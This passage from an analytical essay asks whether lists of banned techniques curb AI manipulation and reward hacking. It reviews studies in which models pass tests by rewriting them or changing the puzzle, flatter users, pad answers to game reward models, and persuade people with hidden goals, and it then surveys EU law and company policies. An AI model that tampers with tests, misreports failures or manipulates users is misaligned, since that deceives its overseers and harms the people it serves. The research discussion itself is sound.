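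The episode confirms that real ratings can push a widely used model towards flattery, but it is weaker evidence about bans. OpenAI had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and thought each might have contributed. In a statement quoted by Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, the company also said the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". If that is right, the existing training had restrained flattery fairly well until the new reward outweighed it.

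In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Part of its remedy was to change the goal by giving much more weight to long-term satisfaction. A model trained for long-term satisfaction has less reason to flatter people in ways they later regret, though it could learn to game that measure too.

### A penalty that catches every cheat

Penalties have worked much better where the trainers could detect every violation. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used an arithmetic puzzle, such as making 32 from 3, 5 and 7 using each number once (5 × 7 − 3). The model received one file for its solution and another containing the test that checked it. It could edit both, so it could pass by solving the puzzle, by rewriting the test to accept anything, or by changing the puzzle to one it could solve.

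The researchers first trained several models on about 15,600 worked examples produced by o4-mini, an OpenAI model, which had cheated unprompted in about 1.2% of them. They then used reinforcement learning to reward any answer that passed the test. One model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, ended up cheating on 96% of the puzzles. It had not learned to cheat when the researchers used reinforcement learning alone.

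When the training was repeated with a penalty for cheating, an honest solution earned 1, a failure earned 0, and a cheat earned 1 − p, where the penalty p was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, and larger penalties reduced it more. The model kept getting better at solving the puzzles honestly.

Even the largest penalty left cheating more profitable than failure. The penalties could still work because this kind of training compares several attempts at the same puzzle and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose that six of eight attempts solve a puzzle honestly and two cheat under the smallest penalty. The average reward is then

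(6 × 1 + 2 × 0.75) / 8 ≈ 0.94

The cheats earn 0.75, which is below the average, so training discourages them. If the puzzle is too hard and the other six attempts fail, the average is only 0.19, and training encourages the cheats. A moderate penalty is therefore enough when the model has a good honest alternative, but not when cheating is the only way to get any reward. Similarly, a fine may lead a seller with a decent mattress to sell it honestly, but a seller whose mattress nobody would knowingly buy can only switch to other tricks.

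Khalifa and colleagues also tried instructing the model not to edit the test. This reduced cheating faster than the penalties did, but it damaged the model's performance. The share of puzzles it solved honestly settled near 40% with a mild instruction and fell to zero with a stricter one. Removing the cheating examples before any training worked best. Cheating stayed close to zero, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Filtering worked here because the researchers could check the arithmetic in every example instead of relying on another model's judgment.

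#### Did the penalty carry over?

The most important result for the thesis comes from two other sets of programming problems, HumanEval and LeetCodeDataset, which the models had not trained on. Models that cheated on these problems mostly did so in a different way, by copying the expected answers to the visible tests into their programs so that the programs passed without doing the required calculation. As the penalty on the number puzzles rose, the share of passing solutions that cheated fell from 38% to 15% on HumanEval and from 14% to 3% on LeetCodeDataset.

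A penalty for one kind of cheating therefore reduced another kind, roughly as Armstrong hoped. But before the training on number puzzles, the original model had cheated in only 3% of its passing HumanEval solutions. Most of the cheating was a habit that the training had created and spread to new tasks. The penalty weakened the habit while it was forming, and the remaining 15% was still five times the original rate. This is encouraging for a developer who can apply penalties throughout training, but it is weaker evidence that a late penalty could remove a habit a model already has.

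The penalty also depended on an unusually good detector. A model could cheat at the number puzzles only by changing parts of the files it was supposed to leave alone, such as the test or the puzzle itself, so a program could find every cheat by comparing the files before and after.

A narrower ban that penalized only edits to the test might well have failed. After the worked examples and reinforcement learning, the Qwen2.5-7B model cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test. A smaller model, which had reinforcement learning alone, left the test untouched and changed the target number every time it cheated. Under the narrower ban, the larger model could still have cheated effectively by changing the target number in the other file.

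Khalifa and colleagues note that their task covers only open cheating within a single reply, not deception spread over a long conversation. A chatbot that gradually makes someone dependent on it may never write a sentence that a friend wouldn't, so there would be no single piece of evidence, such as an altered file, to find.

### A list that grows during training

Many tasks have no exact check of this kind. For these, developers often use a reward model, a program trained on human comparisons to predict which of two replies people would prefer. A language model trained to score well on it tends to find features that raise the score without improving the reply.

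*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) describes Dynalize, a system that adds penalties as new forms of reward hacking appear. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies, along with which ones the reward model favoured, and looks for suspicious patterns. It can add one penalty to the list each time, but only if it finds the pattern in replies to at least two different prompts. A smaller model then checks every new reply against the whole list and subtracts half a point for each match. The system drops a penalty when no reply in a training step triggers it.

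The researchers tested Dynalize on two tasks, counselling patients and writing short stories. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model for 200 steps, once with the reward model alone and once with Dynalize, and measured quality with separate benchmarks.

| Task and measure | Reward model alone | With Dynalize |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling: best quality score | 3.69 | 3.92 |
| Counselling: average over steps 150–200 | 3.39 | 3.84 |
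| Counselling: reward model's score over the same steps | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Stories: best quality score | 58.9 | 62.1 |
| Stories: average over steps 150–200 | 56.0 | 60.8 |
| Stories: reward model's score over the same steps | 12.19 | 10.93 |

Training on the reward model alone raised its scores but made the replies worse. Dynalize scored lower on the reward model but kept most of the improvement in quality, although quality still fell slightly from its peak. The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, so the penalties and the judgments could have reflected the same preferences. But Dynalize kept its advantage when a different model, Kimi K3, was the judge.

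The tricks were often absurd. Without penalties, about 60% of the counselling replies came to begin with "Okay", and nearly every story contained the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. Other patterns, such as several questions combined into one, mattered more to a patient. By the end of training, more than 90% of the unpenalized model's counselling replies showed at least one of the 20 patterns Dynalize had found. Its replies averaged more than four patterns each, while Dynalize's averaged fewer than two.

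Some patterns disappeared within a few training steps of being penalized, but the most common ones persisted at a low rate, so the list of penalties tended to grow. The model also showed little sign of generalizing from one penalty to the next. With Dynalize, the habit of starting with "Okay" spread just as it had without penalties, until the list included a penalty that explicitly covered it.

#### Fixed corrections and updated ones

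If tricks keep appearing, a developer might prefer to repair the reward model permanently. Baldo and colleagues tried this for the counselling task. They used the patterns Dynalize had discovered to build about 15,000 new comparisons, each pairing a good reply that showed none of the patterns with a reply that showed at least one. They added these to the roughly 30,000 original comparisons and trained a new reward model on the combined set.

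A language model trained on the repaired reward model gamed it as well. The quality of its replies rose and then declined while the reward model's score kept climbing. The patterns Dynalize found were mostly different from the first set, so the repair had changed how the model gamed the score but hadn't stopped it. Continued updating still helped, because training with Dynalize on the repaired reward model again gave better replies than training on that reward model alone.

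This is good evidence of substitution after a fixed correction, but less direct evidence about fixed lists, because a reward model learns from examples and does not apply explicit prohibitions. The main experiment compares updated penalties with no penalties, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the updating. A third run that used the final list of 20 penalties throughout would help answer that.

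Dynalize could act every five steps, before most habits had spread far. An AI developer can therefore update a list of forbidden behaviours much faster than a consumer regulator, at least while the model is still in training.

Dynalize can penalize only behaviour that has already appeared in several replies, as Baldo and colleagues acknowledge. This would make it weak against the kind of targeting that Williams and colleagues found. Each check covers replies to 16 prompts. If 2% of users are vulnerable and each prompt comes from a random user, a check has only about a 4% chance of including at least two prompts from vulnerable users. Over the 40 checks in a full run, the chance that at least one check does so is about 80%. Even then, the system would still have to recognize the manipulation, and the behaviour might already be well established.

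### Does the penalty cover the behaviour or only its usual forms?

The penalties in these experiments worked best when they covered all of the unwanted behaviour. The file comparison caught every way of cheating at the number puzzles, so the model gained nothing by switching methods. GPT-4o-mini detected lies about bookings but not subtler ways of hiding the same failure, and the model being trained switched to those. Dynalize covered the forms of unwanted behaviour that had appeared so far and needed new penalties as others emerged.

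A study of overlong answers, *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), compares the two approaches more directly. Reward models often give longer answers higher scores, so language models learn to pad. Penalizing length reduced the share of answers that were both longer and worse than an alternative from 42% to 32%. The researchers then targeted the padding itself. They reconstructed the goal that the trained model seemed to be pursuing, broke it down into features, and found that some, such as repetition, needless caveats and long-winded elaboration, were unusually prominent in padded answers. Penalizing those features reduced the share to 16%.

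Length is a poor measure of padding because a long answer can be useful and a short one can waste words. The features came closer to measuring padding itself. But to find them, the researchers needed examples that people had already identified as bad, typically between 100 and 500. The method therefore works for a known problem that takes many forms, and Beigi and colleagues accept that it is less suited to a problem nobody has anticipated.

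A similar problem arises with a model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), penalizing shortcuts in the reasoning reduced how often it mentioned them, but not necessarily how often the model took them.

Coverage may not fully explain why these results differ. The experiments used different models and tasks, and some penalized bad behaviour while others only withheld a reward for it. A cleaner experiment would be to train two copies of the same model on the number puzzles, penalizing one for every kind of tampering and the other only for rewriting the test. If the second copy switched to changing the target number and the first did not, coverage would be the only possible cause.

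Full coverage is much harder for manipulation than for file tampering. Asking a traveller about the weather in New York is considerate if a blizzard is coming, but manipulative if it is meant to discourage the trip and hide a failed booking. No filter could tell the two apart from the words alone, so a ban on discouraging remarks would also forbid good advice.

For some tasks, though, a developer can replace the ban with a requirement. In the booking task, the rule could be that whenever the tool reports an error, the model's next reply must say that the booking failed. A program could check this by comparing the reply with the tool's record. Lying about the booking, discouraging the trip and carrying on as if nothing had happened would all break this rule, without anyone having to list them. A model might still bury the admission in a long paragraph, but the user would at least be told that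 the booking failed. The developer has to know which fact the user needs, which is simple for a failed booking but much harder when someone asks a chatbot whether to give up smoking.

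## How much persuasion is left when the named techniques are removed?

The training experiments mostly recorded what models did, usually to simulated users. To find out what a ban would protect people from, researchers have to test models with real people and measure both propensity (how often a model uses manipulative cues) and efficacy (how far its messages change beliefs or behaviour). A list of banned cues directly limits propensity, but it limits efficacy only if those cues account for much of the persuasive effect.

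### Eight cues and 10,101 people

Akbulut and colleagues measured both in nine studies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. The conversations covered public policy, investments and health supplements. The researchers looked for eight cues: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, making people doubt the sources around them, making people doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity.

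Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after chatting with the model for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering money into a risky fund. For one group, the researchers told it to use the cues. For another, they kept the same goal but left out that instruction, and told it not to deceive people or invent misinformation. A control group read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for instance by signing a petition or investing a bonus.

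In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a cue when it had instructions to use cues, and 8.8% did without those instructions.

| Subject and result | Cards | Model told not to deceive | Model told to use cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Policy: agreed to sign petition | 34% | 39% | 40% |
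| Finance: switched sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: strengthened view* | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: switched sides* | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: strengthened view* | 58% | 50% | 59% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

(The percentages come from the published counts. An asterisk marks a significant difference between the two AI groups. "Switched sides" covers people who started on the opposite side from the one the model or cards favoured, and "strengthened view" covers everyone else.)

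On policy, a 71% drop in the share of replies with cues made no significant difference to any measure of persuasion. This is the clearest support for the thesis in these studies, but the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect. A rough 95% interval for the effect of the cue instructions on switching sides runs from a 2-point decrease to a 10-point increase. The model also used some cues without being told to. If cues appeared at random, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one without the cue instructions, compared with 84% with them. The study therefore compares heavy use of cues with light use, not with a complete ban.

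In finance, the cue instructions did add 7 points to the share of people who strengthened their view, but the model far outperformed the cards even without those instructions.

In health, the model did no better than the cards unless it had instructions to use the cues, and it was significantly worse at strengthening views, so a ban on the listed cues might have worked well there. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training made the model stiff on medical subjects, and participants did find it repetitive. The health cards, presented as reviews from a focus group, were also unusually persuasive. But the two versions of the model differed in more than their instructions about cues, since only one was told not to deceive, and the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. It is therefore unclear how much of the difference in health came from the eight cues. Participants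 in India also often responded differently from those in Britain and the United States.

Some cues may not have helped the model. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change in beliefs and behaviour, while maligning others and sowing doubt about people's sources were correlated with more belief change. These correlations may not be causal, because the model chose its cues as it talked, and stubborn participants may have prompted more appeals to fear. The researchers also didn't correct for testing many combinations of cues and outcomes, some of which would look significant by chance. The language model that counted the cues was about 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a set of mostly borderline ones.

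Another experiment suggests that a persuader with a goal doesn't need instructions on technique. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), people switched to a harmful financial option in 61.4% of cases after talking to an agent with a hidden goal. The figure was 59.6% when the agent also had a set of manipulative strategies, and 28.3% with a neutral agent. However, the first agent was free to find manipulative techniques by itself, so this result doesn't show that such techniques are useless.

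### Large numbers of factual claims

Much of the persuasion that doesn't depend on these cues seems to come from facts, or from statements that sound like facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with 19 language models. They gave each model one of eight instructions at random. Models told "Be as persuasive as you can" moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them by 10.6 points, 27% more. Appealing to people's moral values worked less well than the plain instruction. Personalisation added less than half a point on average.

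Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the experimental conditions, and 75% among models that had been through their developers' own training. A persuader that obeyed a ban on Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues could still use its best technique for changing political opinions, which is to make many factual claims.

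The claims became less accurate as the models became more persuasive. Instructing one version of GPT-4o to use facts reduced its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a program to predict which of several draft replies would persuade best. Choosing replies this way made open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. In the most persuasive combinations of model, instruction and training, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

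But the falsehoods themselves don't seem to have persuaded people. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. If that holds generally, a persuader forced to drop its false claims could be almost as persuasive with true ones, as long as it could find enough of them.

In a follow-up, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested the importance of volume by restricting it. They first set AI systems against people including 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared in advance and competed for cash prizes, but the AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. The researchers then coached 43 of the debaters and limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at human speed. The AI's claims fell from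 about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared.

The limit on length and speed reduced the AI's effect from about 14 points to a little under 10, leaving about 70% of the persuasion in place. Such a limit has an advantage over a list of banned techniques because it applies to every message, whatever technique is used. However, it would also get in the way of a chatbot explaining a tax form.

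Much of that persuasion faded with time, and when researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the unrestricted AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A single conversation may therefore have little lasting effect on someone's politics, though it could matter a great deal if the person votes or spends money the next day.

### Signing, selling and buying

Facts are less useful for getting people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested eight strategies for getting people to sign real petitions, including stirring up emotion, helping people plan how they would act, building up from small commitments and warning of later regret. All eight raised signing, by amounts ranging from 16.2 percentage points for giving facts about the issue to 23.7 points for letting the model combine all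 the other strategies.

If a rule had banned seven of these strategies and left only the weakest, the persuader would have kept 68% of the best strategy's effect. This resembles the exponential version of the earlier toy model, where many techniques are nearly as good as the best, so banning a list of them achieves little.

The same strategies differed far more in their effect on attitudes, from almost nothing to a quarter of a standard deviation (a measure of how much people's views vary). A list could make much more difference to attitudes, but only by banning the most effective strategy, which was giving people facts. Because most of the eight strategies are ordinary campaigning, the experiment shows how easily one technique can replace another but doesn't measure how much manipulation would remain.

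Training a model to win customers can make it more persuasive but less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models on the choices of simulated customers, voters and social media users, while instructing the models to stay truthful. Harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons. The largest relative increase was in one model's social media posts, where disinformation rose 189%, from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. In the other model's posts, it fell from 7.8% to 5.5%.

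The sales results suggest that lying contributed little to the models' success. One model misrepresented the product in 2.6% of its pitches after training, up from 2.3% before. El and Zou showed pairs of product descriptions to real people, who preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). An extra false claim in 0.3% of pitches can explain very little of that preference. Unless the automated checker missed many false claims, a perfectly enforced ban on misrepresentation would have preserved almost all of the improvement.

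A shopping experiment gives a better idea of what a persuader loses by giving up obvious techniques. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American readers to choose an e-book, and secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When a chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% of people chose one. That share was 61.2% when the researchers told the chatbot to promote the sponsored books actively, and 40.7% when they told it to promote them so subtly that nobody would notice.

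The researchers had not banned any technique, but the subtle chatbots toned down their most visible ones, as a seller might when a regulator is watching. As a result, they lost about 60% of the extra influence gained from active promotion. This is substantial evidence that removing obvious techniques can protect people, although the chatbots still had a considerable effect.

The techniques most strongly associated with success would be hard to put on a list of banned techniques. The chatbots added caveats and warnings about the books that weren't sponsored, or described them in a few flat words. They rarely made things up outright. As with the failed bookings, a ban on discouraging remarks would also forbid honest advice.

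### Is what remains honest argument?

A defender of enumerated bans could accept all of these results and say that the bans would have succeeded, because what remains is persuasion by relevant facts. This is the most serious objection to the thesis, and measuring belief change can't settle it. If someone's support for a policy rises from 40 to 75, the score doesn't show whether they learned something or were misled.

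One way to separate the two is to test how well a model can argue for something false. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had GPT-4o argue for or against it. When the model was free to lie, arguing for the theory raised belief by 11.9 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.9. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate and truthful arguments, it raised belief by 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0.

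A single broad instruction therefore removed about 60% of the influence in favour of the theories, with no significant loss of influence against them. This supports the objection, since much of the persuasion that survived a rule about truth was worth keeping. It also suggests that a general requirement can do more than a list of cues. Some models already behave as though they had such a requirement. When told to promote the theories and allowed to invent evidence, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against them, and belief fell by 14 points. Three other leading models complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

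The remaining 4.6 points count against the objection. Fact-checking found that 91% of the theories in these conversations and the earlier GPT-4o ones were false. Under the truth instruction, however, only 5.9% of the claims the model made for those theories were clearly false. The model could still mislead people by choosing suggestive true statements and leaving out the context, which Costello and colleagues call paltering. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that after an AI shopping assistant was trained on human feedback, paltering became the most harmful of its misleading techniques.

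A careful listener can be misled this way too. Take the earlier seller who has ten facts about a mattress and room to mention three. Suppose that half of all mattresses are good, with seven favourable facts, and half are poor, with three. If the seller chose facts at random, all three would be favourable for 35 in 120 good mattresses and 1 in 120 poor ones. A shopper who heard three favourable facts and assumed that the choice was random would therefore be

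35 / (35 + 1) ≈ 97%

sure that the mattress was good. But a seller who deliberately picks favourable facts can find three for either kind, so hearing them should leave the shopper at 50%. Every fact is true and the shopper's arithmetic is correct. The mistake is about how the seller chose the facts.

So the legitimacy of the remaining influence depends partly on whether people know that someone is selecting the facts for a purpose, and can allow for it. Akbulut and colleagues hid the model's goal from participants. In one condition of the bookshop experiment, Salvi and colleagues warned people that the chatbot would promote certain books and labelled those books "Sponsored". 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, not significantly fewer than without the warning. People are also poor at noticing false claims. In the contest with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship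 between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and people's sense that it had lied.

On the other side, the book buyers who had faced active promotion were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. After learning about the promotion, only about 5% of them switched to the money. But being content with a book doesn't show that the choice was well informed, because people who heard only a flat description of a better book wouldn't know what they had missed. For much the same reason, Emma's satisfied customers didn't show that its discounts were honest.

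A stronger test would check whether a changed belief survives once people learn what the persuader got wrong or left out. Costello and colleagues ran part of this test by correcting the model's false claims in a second conversation. After the correction, people who had heard the model argue for a conspiracy theory believed it less than they had at the start, while the effect of arguing against a theory survived. The same test for policy or finance would also have to supply the omitted facts, because a persuader that obeyed a ban on lying would leave no false claims to correct.

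## How do AI laws and usage policies define forbidden manipulation?

The European Union has made one kind of AI manipulation illegal, several governments have written rules for companion chatbots, and AI companies publish rules for their users and their models. Most of these laws and policies name specific techniques but also use broader language.

### The ban in the EU's AI Act

Article 5 of the AI Act lists things that nobody may do with AI, and its first item, Article 5(1)(a), covers manipulation. A page by a German regulator, Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, breaks the item into four conditions, all of which must hold:

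1. Someone sells, supplies or uses an AI system.
2. The system deploys subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The objective or the effect is to materially distort people's behaviour.
4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The full wording of the third condition in *Article 5* is stricter than this summary. The distortion must come from "appreciably impairing" people's "ability to make an informed decision", and it must lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken.

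For the second condition, the Commission's original proposal listed only "subliminal techniques", and critics objected that this missed most of the ways AI might manipulate people. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Parliament's amendments led to the addition of manipulative and deceptive techniques. Without that change, the ban would have resembled the old bans on subliminal advertising, which did little to restrict advertisers. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the official guidelines still illustrate subliminal techniques with a traditional example, images or text that flash up during a video too quickly for viewers to notice.

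"Manipulative" and "deceptive" are broad categories, so this part of the ban now works more like a general clause than a blacklist and can cover techniques nobody has named yet. The word "purposefully" could still leave a gap, because an optimizer can arrive at manipulation without anyone planning it. The same round of amendments reduced this problem by extending the ban to systems that have the effect of distorting behaviour, even if that isn't their objective.

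The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, discuss technique, distortion and harm in turn. Under the guidelines, a system that picks up manipulative techniques in training can fall under the ban even if its developer never intended this. The therapy chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on user ratings, which learned to encourage gambling, could therefore meet the condition on technique.

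The fourth condition has changed too. The original proposal covered only physical and psychological harm. A recital (an explanatory passage at the start of the law) adds harm to people's "financial interests", in the version published in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. But the harm must be significant, and lawmakers slightly tightened the test of likelihood from "likely" in Parliament's June 2023 draft, quoted in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), to "reasonably likely" in the final text.

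#### One chatbot, five versions

An invented chatbot that sells shares in a risky fund shows how the conditions combine. The table describes what happens to a typical customer.

| What the chatbot does | Forbidden technique? | Changed decision? | Significant harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents a deadline, and the customer loses most of their savings | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Invents a deadline, and the customer loses £30 | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
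| Invents a deadline, but the customer had already decided to invest their savings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gives three true facts in the fund's favour and leaves out seven against it, and the customer loses most of their savings | Arguable | Yes | Yes |
| Explains the fund fairly, and the customer loses most of their savings | No | Perhaps | Yes |

The Act clearly forbids only the first version. The second is not covered because the trick worked but did little damage, a gap typical of outcome tests. The fourth may not be covered because it did a lot of damage but no single statement was false, a gap typical of method-based rules. A rule that requires both a bad method and a bad outcome has both gaps.

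An authority must also prove each extra condition. Suppose it can prove the technique in 80% of the cases that deserve a ban, the changed decision in 80% and the harm in 80%, and that its chances of proving each are independent. It can then prove all three in 0.8³, or about 51%, of those cases.

Lawmakers had reasons to accept this. According to the blog post *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, an unconditional ban on "manipulative AI" would seem to cover "most of the modern consumer internet". The maximum fine of €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, would also be out of proportion to a £30 loss. The second version of the chatbot remains illegal under consumer law, because the European blacklist prohibits false deadlines regardless of the harm they do.

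#### How much harm is significant?

The Act does not define "significant harm". *Significant Harm in EU Law*, the summary of a talk about voice assistants, argues that this leaves too much to whoever interprets the law. Denemark (2025), in *Regulating the Unseen*, also finds the term ambiguous. The Commission's guidelines suggest considering how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are, but they don't set a numerical threshold.

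Small losses spread over many people are especially hard to assess. If a million customers each lose £30, together they lose £30 million. The ban mentions harm to a "group of persons", so an authority could try to add up the losses. A company could reply that a group hasn't suffered significant harm if none of its members has. This matters particularly for AI because a program can take a little from a very large number of people.

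The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and fines became possible on 2 August that year, according to Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices*. The law firm expects courts and authorities to find the Commission's nonbinding guidelines persuasive. There is no well-known case of an authority punishing a company under Article 5(1)(a), so nobody can yet say how courts will treat the borderline versions.

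### What companies forbid their users to do

A usage policy is a contract between an AI company and its customers, and the company can cut off anyone who breaks it. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), in force since 29 October 2025, set out broad principles, each followed by a list. The list of banned uses under "Protect people", for example, begins with "threats, intimidation, harassment, or defamation". Elsewhere, the policies forbid using the company's services to manipulate or deceive people, but they do not define manipulation. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to such documents, found these core prohibitions unchanged in July 2026.

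OpenAI gives some of the detail on separate pages. *Using ChatGPT agent in line with our policies* (2025) bans using a program that acts on the user's behalf for "Deceiving others for financial gain or manipulation". *Political Campaigning Restrictions* bans "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. It describes its examples as "non-exhaustive", so a user can't defend a campaign by pointing out that it matches none of them.

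A second reason the campaign rule resists substitution is that it depends on what the messages advocate and how widely they go out. A campaign that replaces appeals to fear with statistics still breaks it. But the rule also prevents an honest candidate from using the service to produce leaflets in bulk, even if they contain only accurate facts.

Anthropic, by contrast, replaced a broad ban on campaign material in September 2025 with narrower prohibitions on political uses that deceive people, disrupt democratic processes or target particular voters. The change permits honest campaigning that the old ban blocked, but it also gives dishonest campaigns more room to look for methods the policy doesn't cover. The rest of Anthropic's usage policy mainly lists examples under headings such as fraud and misinformation.

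The December 2024 version of Google's policy for its generative AI products focuses on deception. It lists fraud, impersonation and misleading claims of expertise, and several items apply only if the user intends to deceive. The policy would be harder to apply to a seller who uses Google's model to write a misleading selection of true facts than to one who invents a qualification.

#### What is known about enforcement

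Companies publish reports on some of the users they have removed. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scams and covert political operations. These reports show that companies enforce their policies against organized abuse, but not how often they act against ordinary businesses whose sales messages manipulate people, or how many such businesses they miss.

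Even a careful company would miss many violations, because a request for a friendly email about a sale looks the same whether the sale is real or invented. OpenAI acknowledges in its rules for its models that scams and spam are hard to stop at the model level, because they depend on what people do with the text afterwards.

### What companies tell their models

Those rules are in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior". The October 2025 version gives each instruction a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override instructions at the highest levels, but users and developers (businesses that build products on the models) can change many of the others.

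The Model Spec contains all three kinds of provision. Its rule on politics bans a technique, writing messages "specifically designed to manipulate the political views" of particular people or demographic groups. A model should refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. It may instead offer to write a persuasive letter that isn't aimed at him personally, which is in effect the nearest unblocked strategy.

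This rule's effect depends on how much targeting adds to persuasion. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalisation added very little. If that is typical, the rule removes a small part of a model's political influence. The experiments didn't test messages that exploit a person's known weakness, like the letter to the neighbour, and the rule may do more against those.

OpenAI did anticipate one way around the rule. In one example, a man describes himself as a 41-year-old father of two daughters and asks the model to change his mind about a candidate. The model should give him general arguments and relevant information instead of a tailored case. According to the commentary, anyone could otherwise get a tailored message by posing as the person they wanted to influence.

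A second provision sets out the principle that a model must never steer users towards "an agenda of its own". Steering can include hiding relevant facts and "selective emphasis or omission of certain viewpoints", so the rule covers misleading selections of true facts, which a ban on lying would miss. A related rule forbids models from pursuing revenue for OpenAI. For example, if someone short of money asks about upgrading from the free plan, the model should say that it may be enough.

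But the agenda in a sales conversation is usually the shop's. In another example, a shop has told its chatbot to steer people who ask about competitors towards the shop's own products, and the model should comply. The rule against lying, which also covers withholding important information, is only a default, and a developer can explicitly instruct the model to override it. OpenAI's usage policies then have to stop developers who abuse this freedom. These rules therefore protect a customer better from a model's own aims than from those of the business using it.

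The third kind of provision concerns outcomes. A model may not have any relationship with a user that "undermines the user's capacity or desire for meaningful human interactions". OpenAI added this rule in October 2025, along with a narrower one against unprompted flirtation and undue familiarity. Users and developers cannot override either rule.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies more on principles. It tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's ability to reason, and to appeal to emotion or self-interest only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. As a test, it suggests that if Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing how it is influencing someone, something has probably gone wrong. It also bars businesses from directing Claude to manipulate users against their own interests, for example through false urgency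 or threats.

The disclosure test would rule out the subtle promotion in the bookshop experiment, but it might not have protected the readers, since warnings and labels made no significant difference there. Influence that passes the test may still work on people who have been told about it.

The table gives examples of each kind of provision. A dash means that the document has no clear example.

| Document | Named techniques or uses | Principles | Outcomes |
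|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Subliminal techniques | No manipulative or deceptive techniques | Distorted decisions and significant harm |
| OpenAI's usage policies | Threats, mass campaign messages | No manipulating or deceiving people | Interference with human rights |
| Anthropic's usage policy | Fraud, voter targeting | No deceptive political uses | Disruption of democratic processes |
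| Google's usage policy | Fraud, impersonation | No misleading activities | – |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | Political messages aimed at particular groups | No agenda of the model's own | Weakened human relationships |
| Anthropic's constitution | False urgency, threats | No bypassing of people's reason | Damage to users' interests |

#### Do the models follow the documents?

A written principle affects a model's behavior only if training makes the model act on it. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers against published rules. When a developer's own model judged the answers, GPT-4.1 followed OpenAI's rules 79% of the time on average and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's 84% of the time. GPT-4.1 scored below its average on the rule about avoiding political manipulation, which is one of the more precisely worded rules.

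Both companies have since released much stronger models, so these figures are a poor guide to current behaviour. But they do show that models can break a rule even when its wording is clear. OpenAI acknowledges in the Model Spec that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect" the document.

### When a chatbot won't let people leave

Companion chatbots, which offer friendship or romance, are a good test of all these rules. Many of the apps make more money from advertising or subscriptions when users stay longer. Users often announce that they are leaving, and *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how the chatbots respond.

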